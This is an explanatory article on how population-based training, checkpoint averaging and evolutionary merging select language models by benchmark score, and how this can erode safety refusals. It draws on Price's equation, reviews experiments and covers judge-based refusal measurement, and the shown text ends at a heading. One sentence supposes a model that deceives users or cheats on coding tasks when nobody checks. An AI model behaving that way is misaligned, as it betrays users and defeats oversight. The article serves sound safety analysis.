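# Evolving and merging AI models by benchmark score, and what happens to their safety training

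## Choosing models by their scores

Developers produce some AI models by search. They train or assemble many candidates, score each one on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers), keep or copy the best, and often repeat the process. The benchmark usually tests a skill, such as mathematics or translation. Models also have properties that the benchmark does not measure, such as the effects of safety training, which teaches a chatbot to refuse, for example, to help with a poisoning. What happens to those properties when a search keeps the models with the best scores?

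### Weights and ancestors

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. Developers periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

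Most developers start with a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Much safety training is also fine-tuning, on examples in which the right response to a harmful request is to decline. One base model can therefore have many fine-tuned descendants. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) combined a Japanese-language model with two mathematics models, all three descended from Mistral-7B.

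Common ancestry is what makes arithmetic on weights workable. Two networks trained separately from random starts can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, and the average of their weights is then usually junk. Fine-tuned siblings keep the order they inherited. They also tend to sit in one "basin", a region of possible weights across which the loss stays low, as Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain. Their survey gives a bound for the midpoint between two such models, with weights θ₁ and θ₂:

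loss(midpoint) − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights, and L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so siblings lie close together and the midpoint can't be much worse than its parents. However, this guarantee covers only the loss used in the formula. If that loss measures mathematics, the midpoint may be good at mathematics but have lost most of its refusals.

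### Fitness, validation and test

A search ranks its candidates by a score called their fitness. Gradient descent needs a loss that is differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in any weight produces a tiny, calculable change in the loss. It can't use the share of exam questions a model gets right, because a tiny change to one weight usually changes no answers. A search only has to compare candidates, so it can use that share directly as their fitness.

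Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) state in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* that the evaluation function need not be differentiable or match the function that gradient descent optimizes, although the two should correlate. In one experiment, they trained translation models by gradient descent but ranked them by BLEU during the search. BLEU measures how closely a machine translation overlaps with a human one.

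Fitness can therefore be anything a computer can evaluate, including the number of refusals, but it is usually a measure of skill. Akiba and colleagues used accuracy on 1,069 Japanese-language math problems, and gave credit only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The score reflected the language of the reasoning only because they made it an explicit requirement. The score does not depend on how the model answers a request for malware.

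Choosing the model with the highest score also makes that score overstate how good the model is, because fitness scores are noisy and the best of a thousand candidates owes some of its lead to luck. Developers deal with this by splitting their examples. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained the models on one set, had the search choose among them using a validation set, and used a test set only to report results. Their collection of logic puzzles had 161,213 training examples, 229 validation examples and 998 test examples.

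In Jaderberg and colleagues' translation experiment, the search raised BLEU from 23.71 to 24.23 on the validation set and from 22.30 to 22.65 on the test set. The gain on the unseen test text was about two thirds as large as the validation gain. When the same team searched for image generators, they ranked candidates with a scoring network trained on one image collection and reported scores from a network trained on another, because optimising the reported score directly might have overfitted the models to it.

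Keeping the search and test problems separate can take some care. Akiba and colleagues reported results on 250 test problems that the search had never used. For the search, they first considered translating the training problems from the same English collection, but the open mathematics models had already trained on those, so the scores would have been unreliable.

Keeping the test set separate from the validation set helps keep the reported skill score accurate, but if both sets measure only that skill, the test will not detect a loss of safety.

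### Three pipelines

Three kinds of search recur in this literature. Population-based training runs several training jobs at once and replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. Checkpoint averaging blends several versions of one model. Evolutionary merging tests different ways of combining models that other people have fine-tuned.

| Pipeline | What varies | What gets a score | What the pipeline copies or combines |
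|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | Training settings, such as the size of each nudge to the weights | Each model's current checkpoint, at intervals during training | A strong model's weights and settings, copied over a weak model's |
| Averaging checkpoints | Settings of separate fine-tuning runs from one starting model | Nothing in a uniform soup; each trial average in a greedy soup | The weights of several checkpoints, averaged |
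| Evolutionary merging | The recipe: how much of each parent goes in, or which layers | Each merged model | Weights or layers of models fine-tuned for different jobs |

The word "soup" comes from *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). A uniform soup is the average of every fine-tuned model in the batch, so it involves no selection. A greedy soup selects models by taking them in order of validation accuracy, trying each in the average, and keeping it only if the average's validation accuracy does not fall.

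Averaging models can weaken safety training even when scores play no part in choosing which models to include. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned a small model (Qwen 3.5, in three sizes) into five experts, for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. They then merged the experts and tested the results on HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts. At the largest size, with each expert taken at its own best validation loss, the greedy soup refused 23% of the requests. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that greedy selection may drop the safety expert when it hurts accuracy. That is plausible, but the plain average, which includes all five experts, refused only 25.5%. An equal average of five models reduces the safety expert's changes to a fifth of their strength, which could by itself explain most of the low refusal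 rate.

### How these studies measure safety

Nearly all the evidence on safety in these searches comes from one procedure. Researchers send the model a list of harmful requests. A second language model, the judge, reads each request with the model's answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. The share of safe answers is the safe-response rate. Some studies instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, so a lower rate is safer.

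*RAS* (2026) is a typical case. Its judge is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned for judging. The judge labels each answer 1 if the answer directly helps with the harmful request and 0 otherwise, and the attack success rate is the mean of those labels.

A model's safety score depends heavily on the judge's instructions. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a response counts as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and also withholds the harmful content, so a disclaimer followed by that content doesn't count. In *RAS*, a response that is relevant but of no practical use gets a 0, the same as a refusal, so a model can score as safe because it is too incompetent to help with a harmful request. This is a problem for research on merging, because a bad merge can badly damage a model's competence, and its safe-response rate may then go up.

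A model can also reach a perfect rate by refusing everything. Researchers check for this with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, and *Safety Mid-Training* scores such over-refusal separately on the XSTest benchmark. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judges and found a correlation of 0.990 between their verdicts on over-refusal (1 would be perfect agreement), but only 0.356 on whether a model had complied with a harmful request. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. A difference of a few points between two models therefore deserves little weight when only one judge has measured it.

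The choice of test also matters, because merging can lower a model's score on one test and barely change its score on another. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended chat models with their own base models in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, safety scores fell on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and for one of the two models they stayed between 60% and 62% at every proportion.

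Even a good safe-response rate is a narrow measure of alignment, which is whether a system's aims and behavior match what people want. A model could refuse every prompt in HarmBench and still deceive its users, or cheat on a programming task when nobody checks.

### Selection on an unscored trait

Evolutionary biologists know this problem well, since selection for one trait can drag others along with it. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, derived the formula that they now use:

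change in mean q = Cov(z, q) / mean z

Here q is the trait of interest and z is the number of offspring each individual leaves. The covariance, Cov(z, q), is positive when individuals with more offspring tend to have more of the trait, and negative when they tend to have less. Price saw that the formula isn't specific to genes, and gave a college course as an example. If the chance of passing varies with IQ and the course doesn't change anyone's IQ, the formula gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who pass.

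For a model search, let q be a candidate's safe-response rate and z the number of copies the search makes of it. Biologists call z fitness, but in a model search "fitness" means the score. The score affects the outcome only through the rule that uses it to set the number of copies.

Take an invented population of four models, and a search that copies the two most accurate twice each and drops the others.

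| Model | Accuracy (%) | Safe-response rate (%) | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 95 | 0 |
| B | 72 | 90 | 0 |
| C | 74 | 85 | 2 |
| D | 76 | 70 | 2 |

Mean safety falls from 85 to 77.5 in the new population, which is C, C, D, D. The formula gives the same change. The mean number of copies is 1, and the covariance is the mean of the products minus the product of the means: (0 + 0 + 170 + 140)/4 − 1 × 85 = −7.5. The search has changed which models are present without changing how any of them behaves.

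Selecting less strongly for accuracy does less harm to safety. Suppose the search copied models in proportion to their accuracy, so that D got slightly more copies than C, and C slightly more than B. The covariance of accuracy with safety in this population is −20 and mean accuracy is 73, so mean safety would fall by about 0.27 points instead of 7.5.

Selecting for accuracy can also raise safety. If the accuracies stay the same but the safe-response rates are reversed to 70, 85, 90 and 95, copying the two most accurate candidates raises mean safety from 85 to 92.5. With rates of 90, 80, 80 and 90, mean safety stays at 85. Selecting for skill erodes safety when the more skilful candidates happen to be the less safe ones, not as a general rule.

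Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is true by definition and makes no prediction about any particular population, so someone still has to measure the covariance. Gardner rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a straight line fitted to fitness against the trait. If every candidate refuses equally often, the variance is zero and no copying rule can shift the average refusal rate.

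The full equation has a second term, which Gardner calls transmission. It is the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by the number of offspring. Price needed it for students whose IQs do change during the course. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies Price's equation to AI systems that design their own successors, and finds that even mean fitness is certain to rise only when mutation rates are very low.

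When a search copies a whole model, the copy initially behaves the same as the original because their weights are identical. Xu and colleagues' system replaces a weaker model's weights with those of a stronger one, then resumes training under altered settings. Any difference in refusals between the copy and the stronger model comes from that further training.

Merging is different, because the offspring has several parents and is identical to none of them. Suppose the search merges C and D from the invented population, and the result gives safe answers to 60% of harmful prompts. Mean safety has then fallen by 25 points, from 85% to 60%. Selection accounts for 7.5 of those points, because the chosen parents averaged 77.5%, and the merge itself accounts for the other 17.5. By chance, the merge could instead have raised safety.

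This part can be large in real merges. Kozodoi and colleagues also combined their five experts with TIES, a merging method that discards the smallest weight changes and resolves sign conflicts before averaging. The TIES merge refused 53.5% of the harmful requests, while a plain average of the same five experts refused 25.5%. Neither merge was selected from a set of candidates.

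## Population-based training, from 2017

Population-based training (PBT) began as a way to choose training settings without weeks of trial and error. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights but not its hyperparameters, the settings that control training. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The network's performance swings wildly if the rate is too high and hardly improves if it is too low. The best rate also changes during training, so developers need a schedule of values, and the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the length of the run.

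When Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, took up the problem, developers had two main ways to search for good settings. In parallel search, they start many runs at once with different settings and keep the best result. This takes no longer than a single run, but no run makes use of the others' results, and a hopeless run uses as much computing power as a good one. In sequential search, they use the result of each run to choose settings for the next. This generally finds better settings, but if a run takes a week, twenty tries take twenty weeks. DeepMind's team wanted each run to make use of the others' results, without the whole search taking longer than a single run.

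### How the algorithm works

The population is a set of training runs, which Jaderberg and colleagues call workers. Each worker has its own weights, hyperparameters and latest score. The workers all train at the same time, and each one repeats a loop of five functions:

1. *Step* moves the weights once by gradient descent, under the worker's current hyperparameters.
2. *Eval* scores the current weights. This score is the worker's fitness.
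3. *Ready* checks whether the worker has trained for long enough since its last change of settings. The wait was 2,000 steps in the translation experiment, and between one and ten million moves in the games.
4. *Exploit* compares the worker with the rest of the population, and may overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better worker.
5. *Explore* runs only after an overwrite. It alters the copied hyperparameters, eval scores the worker again, and training resumes.

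When training ends, the developer keeps the worker with the highest score.

The developer also has to decide exactly how exploit and explore work. A simple version of exploit is truncation selection, which ranks all the workers by score. Each worker in the bottom 20% copies one picked at random from the top 20%, and the rest continue training. The team also used a more cautious rule, in which a worker is compared with another picked at random and copies it only if the other's average score over the last ten games is higher by a statistically significant margin.

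The explore step usually multiplied each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random. A learning rate of 0.001 would become 0.0008 or 0.0012. These changes compound, so ten cuts in a row leave about 11% of the original rate. The resulting schedule is the sequence of settings that the winner's ancestors happened to train under, rather than one that somebody designed.

Workers save their checkpoints and scores to shared storage, and a worker with a low score loads a higher-scoring checkpoint from there, so no central program has to direct the process. Xu and colleagues applied the same basic loop to language models nine years later.

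### A problem with two weights

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem small enough to follow by hand. The model has two weights, θ₀ and θ₁, and the true objective is

Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²)

Q is highest, at 1.2, when both weights are zero. The workers can read off the value of Q, but they don't know its formula and can't use gradient descent on it. They have to use a stand-in, with hyperparameters h₀ and h₁:

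stand-in = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

Both workers start with both weights at 0.9, where Q is −0.42. One worker has h₀ = 1 and h₁ = 0, so its stand-in depends only on θ₀ and gradient descent never changes θ₁. The other has h₀ = 0 and h₁ = 1, so gradient descent changes only θ₁. Trained separately, each worker reduces one weight to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, so both finish with Q = 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39, and more training doesn't raise it.

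Now the weaker worker copies the stronger one's weights every four steps. In an example with invented numbers, the worker that trains θ₀ has reached (0.2, 0.9), where Q is 0.35, and the worker that trains θ₁ has reached (0.9, 0.3), where Q is 0.30. The θ₁ worker is behind, so it copies the weights (0.2, 0.9) and goes back to reducing θ₁. By the time it reaches (0.2, 0.3), Q is 1.07, far above what either worker could achieve alone. The θ₀ worker is now behind, so it copies those weights and reduces θ₀ further.

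In the published run, the two workers reached the optimum. Most of the improvement came from copying, and a little came from small random changes to the hyperparameters. The example favors the method because each worker has exactly the ability the other lacks.

### The 2017 experiments

The real experiments covered translation, image generation and three sets of games. In the games, the networks learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its weights to make the rewarded actions more likely.

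| Task | Workers | Measure | Baseline | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels in 3D | 40 | Share of human performance | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | Share of human performance | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | Share of human performance | 36% | 39% |
| English–German translation | 32 | BLEU on the test set | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | ImageNet Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

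For the games and translation, the baseline was random search with the same number of workers, so the gains didn't come from extra computing power. For images, the baseline was the best of several hand-designed learning-rate schedules, also with 45 workers.

The gains were uneven. On DeepMind Lab, PBT beat random search on 12 of the 15 levels, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. On Atari, the score for Ms. Pac-Man rose from 6,506 to 9,001. In StarCraft II, where the search tuned only the learning rate, the score on one mini-game rose from 94.6 to 124.7, while the score on another didn't change.

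In translation, experts had put a lot of work into the learning rate and settled on an unusual schedule that starts very low, jumps and then decays. PBT found a very similar schedule without being guided towards it. It also found a dropout schedule that few people would have tried. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and PBT raised the dropout rate almost tenfold, returned it to its starting value, and then slowly raised it again.

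### Selecting on one score and reporting another

In the image experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues guarded against overfitting by ranking workers with one image classifier and reporting results from another. They used both to compute the Inception score, the standard measure at the time, which is high when the classifier recognises each generated picture clearly and the pictures cover many different classes. The ranking classifier was trained on CIFAR, a collection of tiny pictures, and the reporting classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The CIFAR classifier was also much smaller, so it ran faster.

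PBT raised the CIFAR score from 6.38 to 6.80, a gain of 0.42. The ImageNet score, which was not used for selection, rose by 0.44. Almost all of the gain carried over to the second classifier, whereas the translation gain shrank on the test set.

The team also published the highest ImageNet score that any worker reached at any point, which was 7.02 with PBT and 6.48 for the baseline. If they had picked their winners by that score, the gain would have looked like 0.54 instead of 0.44. Nearly a fifth of that gain would have come from how they picked the winners, even though the ImageNet score was not used to guide training.

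Still, the two scores use the same formula with different classifiers. A generator that exploited a weakness in the formula could do well on both.

### Copying weights, copying settings

DeepMind's team tested whether the copied weights or the copied settings helped by trying each alone on four DeepMind Lab levels, with 20 workers. On a maze level with a randomly placed goal, random search scored 82.2, adapting only the settings scored 81.5, and copying only the weights scored 74.2, while doing both scored 96.1. The full method also came first on two of the other levels, but on the fourth, copying weights alone did slightly better. Three of the four levels therefore benefited from combining the two, whereas in the two-weight problem copying produced nearly all the improvement.

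How the hyperparameters change during training also matters. When the team used PBT's final hyperparameters for a whole run, the results were worse than with the full schedule.

PBT did badly with small populations. With ten workers on Atari, its average was below random search on two of the four games, although the differences were within the noise. With 20 workers it was ahead on all four, and with 80 its lead grew on three. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend at least 20 workers, because a small population soon runs out of variety.

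Even a large population eventually loses most of its variety. The team drew family trees for the image generators and for one of the Atari runs, and in both, every worker alive at the end descended from one original worker. An overwritten worker copies everything from one other worker, so the number of founders with surviving descendants can fall but never rise. Luck also plays a part, because an agent that stumbles on a good strategy early gets copied along with everything else about it. Traits that the fitness score doesn't measure therefore come from one founder, even if that founder was unusual, plus any changes from later training. In terms of the Price equation, the variance among the founders has gone to zero.

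### Late bloomers

PBT compares workers by their current scores, and a worker that loses has no chance to catch up. Jaderberg and colleagues called the method greedy from the start, and engineers soon ran into this problem.

Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares an owner with DeepMind, was an early user of PBT. In *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*, Chen (2019) describes using it on a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo aimed to cut false alarms while still finding more than 99% of the pedestrians. PBT cut false alarms by 24% compared with a hand-tuned network and kept the detection rate high. This is an early case of a search that improves one property while keeping a safety-relevant one above a minimum. Gradient descent can't easily do this because such a minimum isn't a smooth loss.

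But Chen also reports that PBT penalised "late-bloomers", networks whose settings would have improved their performance only later. The engineers tried to fix this by dividing the population into niches, where networks competed only with their neighbours, and by giving networks a bonus for differing from the rest.

*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) gives the clearest account of how this happens. A high learning rate keeps the weights moving around, which holds the score down but lets the network find better regions. Cutting the rate lets the weights settle and raises the score at once. The worker that cuts its rate first therefore wins the next comparison, others copy the low rate, and soon the whole population has stopped exploring. Good hand-tuned schedules, by contrast, keep the rate high for much of the run.

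They measured the loss in accuracy on ImageNet, using a standard image classifier and 50 workers. After each search, they trained a new network from scratch with the best schedule found. The schedule from ordinary PBT gave 71.7% accuracy on the test set, compared with 76.6% for a well-known hand-tuned schedule.

Their remedy, FIRE PBT, splits the workers into groups with different fitness functions. In its simplest form there is a greedy group, which works just like ordinary PBT, and what might be called a patient group. The members of the patient group don't compete on their current accuracy. Instead, the system tests how promising their weights are:

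1. A spare worker, the evaluator, copies the weights of a patient member and the hyperparameters of the best greedy member.
2. The evaluator trains for a while and records how its accuracy changes.
3. The system compares this curve with the curves for other patient members, over stretches where they had similar accuracy. The faster the improvement, the higher the patient member's fitness.
4. If the evaluator is improving significantly faster than the greedy member, the greedy member takes over its weights.

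A network can thus spend a long time at a high learning rate in the patient group before it moves to the greedy group for the final gains. With 50 workers, Dalibard and Jaderberg chained three patient groups behind the greedy one. The resulting schedules gave 76.5%, about the same as the hand-tuned one. That's a good result for a search that started without the experts' knowledge, but the search used about as much compute as 50 ordinary training runs.

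FIRE PBT assumes, as Dalibard and Jaderberg state explicitly, that if two networks have similar performance and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, considered this assumption too strong and instead let some workers train for longer before judging them.

They first measured the damage on simulated robots, with 32 workers and a round of selection every million steps. On a walking task, PBT led random search by 3,822 points to 3,309 after 50 million steps. After a billion steps, random search had reached 7,005 and PBT only 3,870. By then PBT was behind on four of the five tasks and about level on the other. Some populations got stuck on tricks such as running on one leg, which scores well enough that any change looks worse.

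Doulazmi and colleagues also ran PBT with every hyperparameter fixed, so that it only copied weights. It could still do worse than 32 runs that never copied each other, and changes to the learning rate could not be the cause. The repeated copying had made the population too uniform to find anything better.

In Doulazmi and colleagues' version, four groups of eight workers run selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, respectively. If a worker from a slower group beats one from a faster group, the faster group can copy its weights and settings. Slower groups can copy only weights from faster ones, so they don't pick up settings selected over short intervals. This version had the highest scores on all five tasks at both time points, including 9,545 on the walking task. It wasn't compared with FIRE PBT, which has no public code.

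Several variants of PBT replace the random factor of 0.8 or 1.2 with a statistical model that predicts which settings will raise the score most. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compared five variants and found that those with such a model tended to be greedier. Earlier work had claimed that these variants approach the best possible schedule, but the paper shows that the guarantee covers only the greedy schedule. Greediness helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and none of the five variants did best on both kinds.

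*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, describes a method that starts with short intervals between selections and restarts with longer ones when progress stalls. At each restart, it shrinks some of the old weights and adds noise, and replaces others with random ones, so that the search can leave a dead end. The method matched or beat five earlier variants on average across eight tasks. Adding noise to the weights is reasonable for a simulated robot, but it would be much riskier for a chatbot, whose safety training is in those same weights and isn't measured by the score used for selection.

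### Capture the Flag

In the experiments so far, the search changed how the models trained, and in DeepMind's next large project with PBT it could also change what they trained for. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019). Two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. Players can tag opponents to send them home, and the team with the most captures after five minutes wins. The agents received only the pixels on the screen and the game points they earned.

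Winning is a poor reward to learn from. An agent takes 4,500 actions in a match but receives only one signal, at the end, for whether its team won, and that signal doesn't show which actions helped. Agents trained on it alone learned nothing. The usual solution is to give points for useful events along the way. Quake's own system awards 6 points for capturing the flag and 1 for picking it up. But somebody has to choose those numbers, and a bad choice teaches the wrong behaviour.

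The team let the search choose them. They listed thirteen events, such as "I picked up the flag" and "Opponents captured the flag", and each agent had its own reward weight for each event. These are separate from the weights of its network. Training then had two objectives:

inner objective = expected total of γᵗ × (reward weight of the event at step t)

outer objective = probability that the agent's team wins

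Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's network to do well on the inner objective, while PBT adjusted the reward weights and hyperparameters to do well on the outer one.

The number γ, which was 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. Agents acted 15 times a second, so a reward seven seconds away counted for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counted for almost nothing. The result of the match therefore had almost no effect on the inner learning. Only the selection was based on who won, and it could change how the agents played by changing what they were rewarded for.

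To select agents, the system compared them in pairs, using ratings from past matches to estimate whether two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. The paper puts the threshold at a 70% chance of winning. The predicted loser copied the winner's network, hyperparameters and reward weights. Each copied hyperparameter and reward weight then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%, so on average fewer than one of the thirteen reward weights changed per copy. The starting weights already ranged from 0.1 to 10, so the agents didn't depend on these mutations for variety.

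The reward weights changed a lot over the 450,000 games of training. Early on, agents got a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents capture a flag both doubled. Agents also defended their home base more towards the end, as the penalty for conceding a flag grew. Jaderberg and colleagues report both trends, but they didn't freeze the penalty to see whether the defending would stop, so it is plausible but not proven that the growing penalty caused it.

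There is better evidence that the evolved rewards made a difference overall. The team trained one population with Quake's standard points and another with evolved rewards, keeping the rest of the set-up the same. They tested both on a simpler game with no opponents, in which two agents fetch flags together. Agents with standard points scored 14 flags per match, and those with evolved rewards scored 23. The complete system, which also had a better memory design, scored 37. In full matches, a pair of agents from the complete system captured on average 16 more flags than a pair of human players. DeepMind had also used PBT on agents that beat humans at StarCraft II, according to HotHardware's *Waymo And DeepMind Collaborate To Teach Self-Driving Cars Like Video Game AI*.

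DeepMind's researchers wrote the list of events and decided whether each was good or bad. The search set only how much each event mattered, based purely on which agents won. A mutation only multiplied a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, so it could never turn a penalty into a reward. DeepMind (2019) therefore overstated a little when it said that the method lets agents "generate their own internal goals".

The same thing could happen to a reward for safety. Suppose a developer trains a population of chatbots with one reward for correct mathematics and another for declining harmful requests, lets the search mutate the weight of each reward, and ranks the chatbots on mathematics alone. If a chatbot's refusal weight shrinks, more of its training goes towards mathematics, so it will tend to rank higher and be copied. The search would then reduce the safety training itself, as well as favour any models that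 happen to refuse less. The developer could prevent the reduction in safety training by keeping the refusal weight out of the search, as DeepMind's team did with the signs of the thirteen events.

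## Averaging checkpoints, from 2022

Population-based training replaces a weaker model's weights with a stronger model's, so whatever the weaker model had learned is lost. Ordinary fine-tuning wastes work in a similar way, because developers try dozens of settings, keep the run with the best validation accuracy and discard the rest. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues showed that averaging the weights of several such runs often produces a more accurate model than the best single run. Averaging requires no further training, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model. An ensemble, the older way to combine models, runs every member on every input and averages the outputs, so an ensemble of ten takes about ten times as much compute.

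### Three recipes

The uniform soup averages every run, so a few bad runs can spoil it. The paper's main recipe is therefore the greedy soup:

1. Score each checkpoint on the validation set and sort them from best to worst.
2. Start with an empty soup.
3. Take the next checkpoint on the list and average it, in equal parts, with those already in the soup.
4. Score this trial average on the validation set. If it is at least as accurate as the current soup, keep the checkpoint. Otherwise drop it for good.
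5. At the end of the list, return the average of the checkpoints that stayed in.

Suppose checkpoints A, B and C have validation accuracies of 80.0%, 79.6% and 79.1%. The soup starts with A. The average of A and B scores 80.5%, so B stays. The average of all three scores 80.2%, so C is left out, even though that average beats each of the three models alone. The final soup is the average of A and B, so a weight of 0.30 in A and 0.36 in B becomes 0.33.

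The soup can't do worse than the best single model on the validation set, because the best model goes in first and the score never falls afterwards. This guarantee covers only the validation score, so the recipe would still drop C even if it were the only checkpoint that reliably refused harmful requests.

The third recipe, the learned soup, uses gradient descent to find the best proportions for mixing the checkpoints. It has to hold all the models in memory at once, which makes it hard to use with large networks.

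### Accuracy and robustness in 2022

Wortsman and colleagues mostly worked with image classifiers. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links pictures to text, 72 times on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. They set aside about 2% of the training images for validation. They also tested the models on five "shifted" datasets, which contain the same kinds of objects in unfamiliar forms, such as sketches.

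| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on the shifted collections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Learned soup | 80.89 | 51.07 |
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |

The greedy soup averaged only five of the 72 models. It scored 0.65 points higher than the best single model on ImageNet and 2.9 points higher on the shifted collections. The shifted images weren't used to choose the five models, so averaging improved something that the selection score didn't measure.

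The greedy soup, which includes only selected models, scored 1.06 points higher than the uniform soup on ImageNet but 0.70 points lower on the shifted collections. Selection may not fully explain this, because the two soups also differ in size. The two best single models also show the risk of relying on one score, since they were half a point apart on ImageNet but four points apart on the shifted collections.

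With a much larger model, ViT-G, the greedy recipe picked 14 of 58 runs and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.72% for the run with the best validation accuracy and 90.88% for the record at the time. The gains were smaller for language. On four text-classification tasks, with 32 fine-tuned models each, greedy soups of the language models BERT and T5 scored 0 to 0.8 points higher than the best single model. Averaging helps with some unscored properties but did not improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which ensembles do improve.

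### Why averaging can work

Models fine-tuned from the same original tend to lie in one basin of low loss. Wortsman and colleagues measured the loss across the plane that passes through CLIP's original weights and two fine-tuned versions. The loss formed a bowl, with the fine-tuned models on different sides and the lowest point between them. Averaging helped most when the two runs had moved away from the original weights in nearly perpendicular directions, as runs with different learning rates, random seeds or image distortions tended to do.

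The paper also derives an approximation for when a two-model soup beats an ensemble of the same two models:

soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ ½α(1 − α) × (disagreement − curvature)

Here α is the share of the second model. Curvature measures how sharply the soup's loss bends upwards along the line between the models, and higher curvature favours the soup. Disagreement measures how far the two models' outputs differ, and it always favours the ensemble. It is small when the models are alike or the soup's predictions are confident. The approximation matched the measured differences well, except at the highest learning rate.

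To check whether two models can be averaged, researchers walk along the straight line between them:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, for α from 0 to 1

They measure the loss at several values of α and calculate the barrier, which Song and Zheng define as

barrier = highest loss on the line − the higher of the two end losses

Suppose two models have losses of 0.50 and 0.54. If the loss never rises above 0.54 on the straight line between them, the barrier is zero and the models are "linearly mode connected". If the loss climbs to 2.30 at the midpoint, the barrier is 1.76 and the average of the two models is useless, even though both are good.

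Shared training usually keeps the barrier low. Wortsman and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Frankle and colleagues, who trained pairs of networks from identical random weights but showed them the data in different orders. The averaged networks did no better than guessing. When a pair shared the first part of its training before splitting, averaging did not reduce accuracy. Models fine-tuned from one base share nearly all of their training.

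Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can still drift apart if the learning rate is high. Wortsman and colleagues found barriers of high loss between such models, but the models were also less accurate, so the greedy recipe left them out. A curved path of low loss sometimes connects two models separated by a barrier, but it doesn't help with averaging because the average lies on the straight line between them.

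The same interpolation works for any measure. For example, a developer could record the safe-response rate at each value of α and see whether it drops at intermediate values while accuracy holds steady.

### One run or several

The checkpoints in an average can come from separate runs or from different moments of a single run. *QAM* (2026) traces the single-run version to stochastic weight averaging (2018). Each step of gradient descent uses only a small batch of examples, so the weights jitter around a good solution instead of settling on it. Averaging recent checkpoints gives weights closer to that solution. Lowering the learning rate has much the same effect.

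NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) shows how similar the effects of averaging checkpoints and lowering the learning rate are. While the learning rate was constant, averages of recent checkpoints scored higher than the checkpoints themselves on 12 benchmarks. As NVIDIA lowered the rate over the last 5 trillion of 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the difference almost disappeared. During the constant phase, the averages gave the developers a good estimate of the model's quality without a separate run at a falling rate.

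Averaging separate runs can do more, because the runs may have learned different things. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, distinguishes runs that differ only in their random seed from "experts" trained for different jobs. Crisostomi writes in *Model Merging* (2026) that companies often average runs trained on the same task, while open-source developers mostly combine models trained on different tasks.

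*Trajectory Soup* (2026) combines both kinds of averaging by taking several checkpoints from each of several runs. It compares, for example, twelve checkpoints from one run with four from each of three runs. The paper uses the same validation signal to rank the checkpoints and to choose which combination to report, and it acknowledges that the reported score is therefore not fully independent of the selection.

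### How developers average language models

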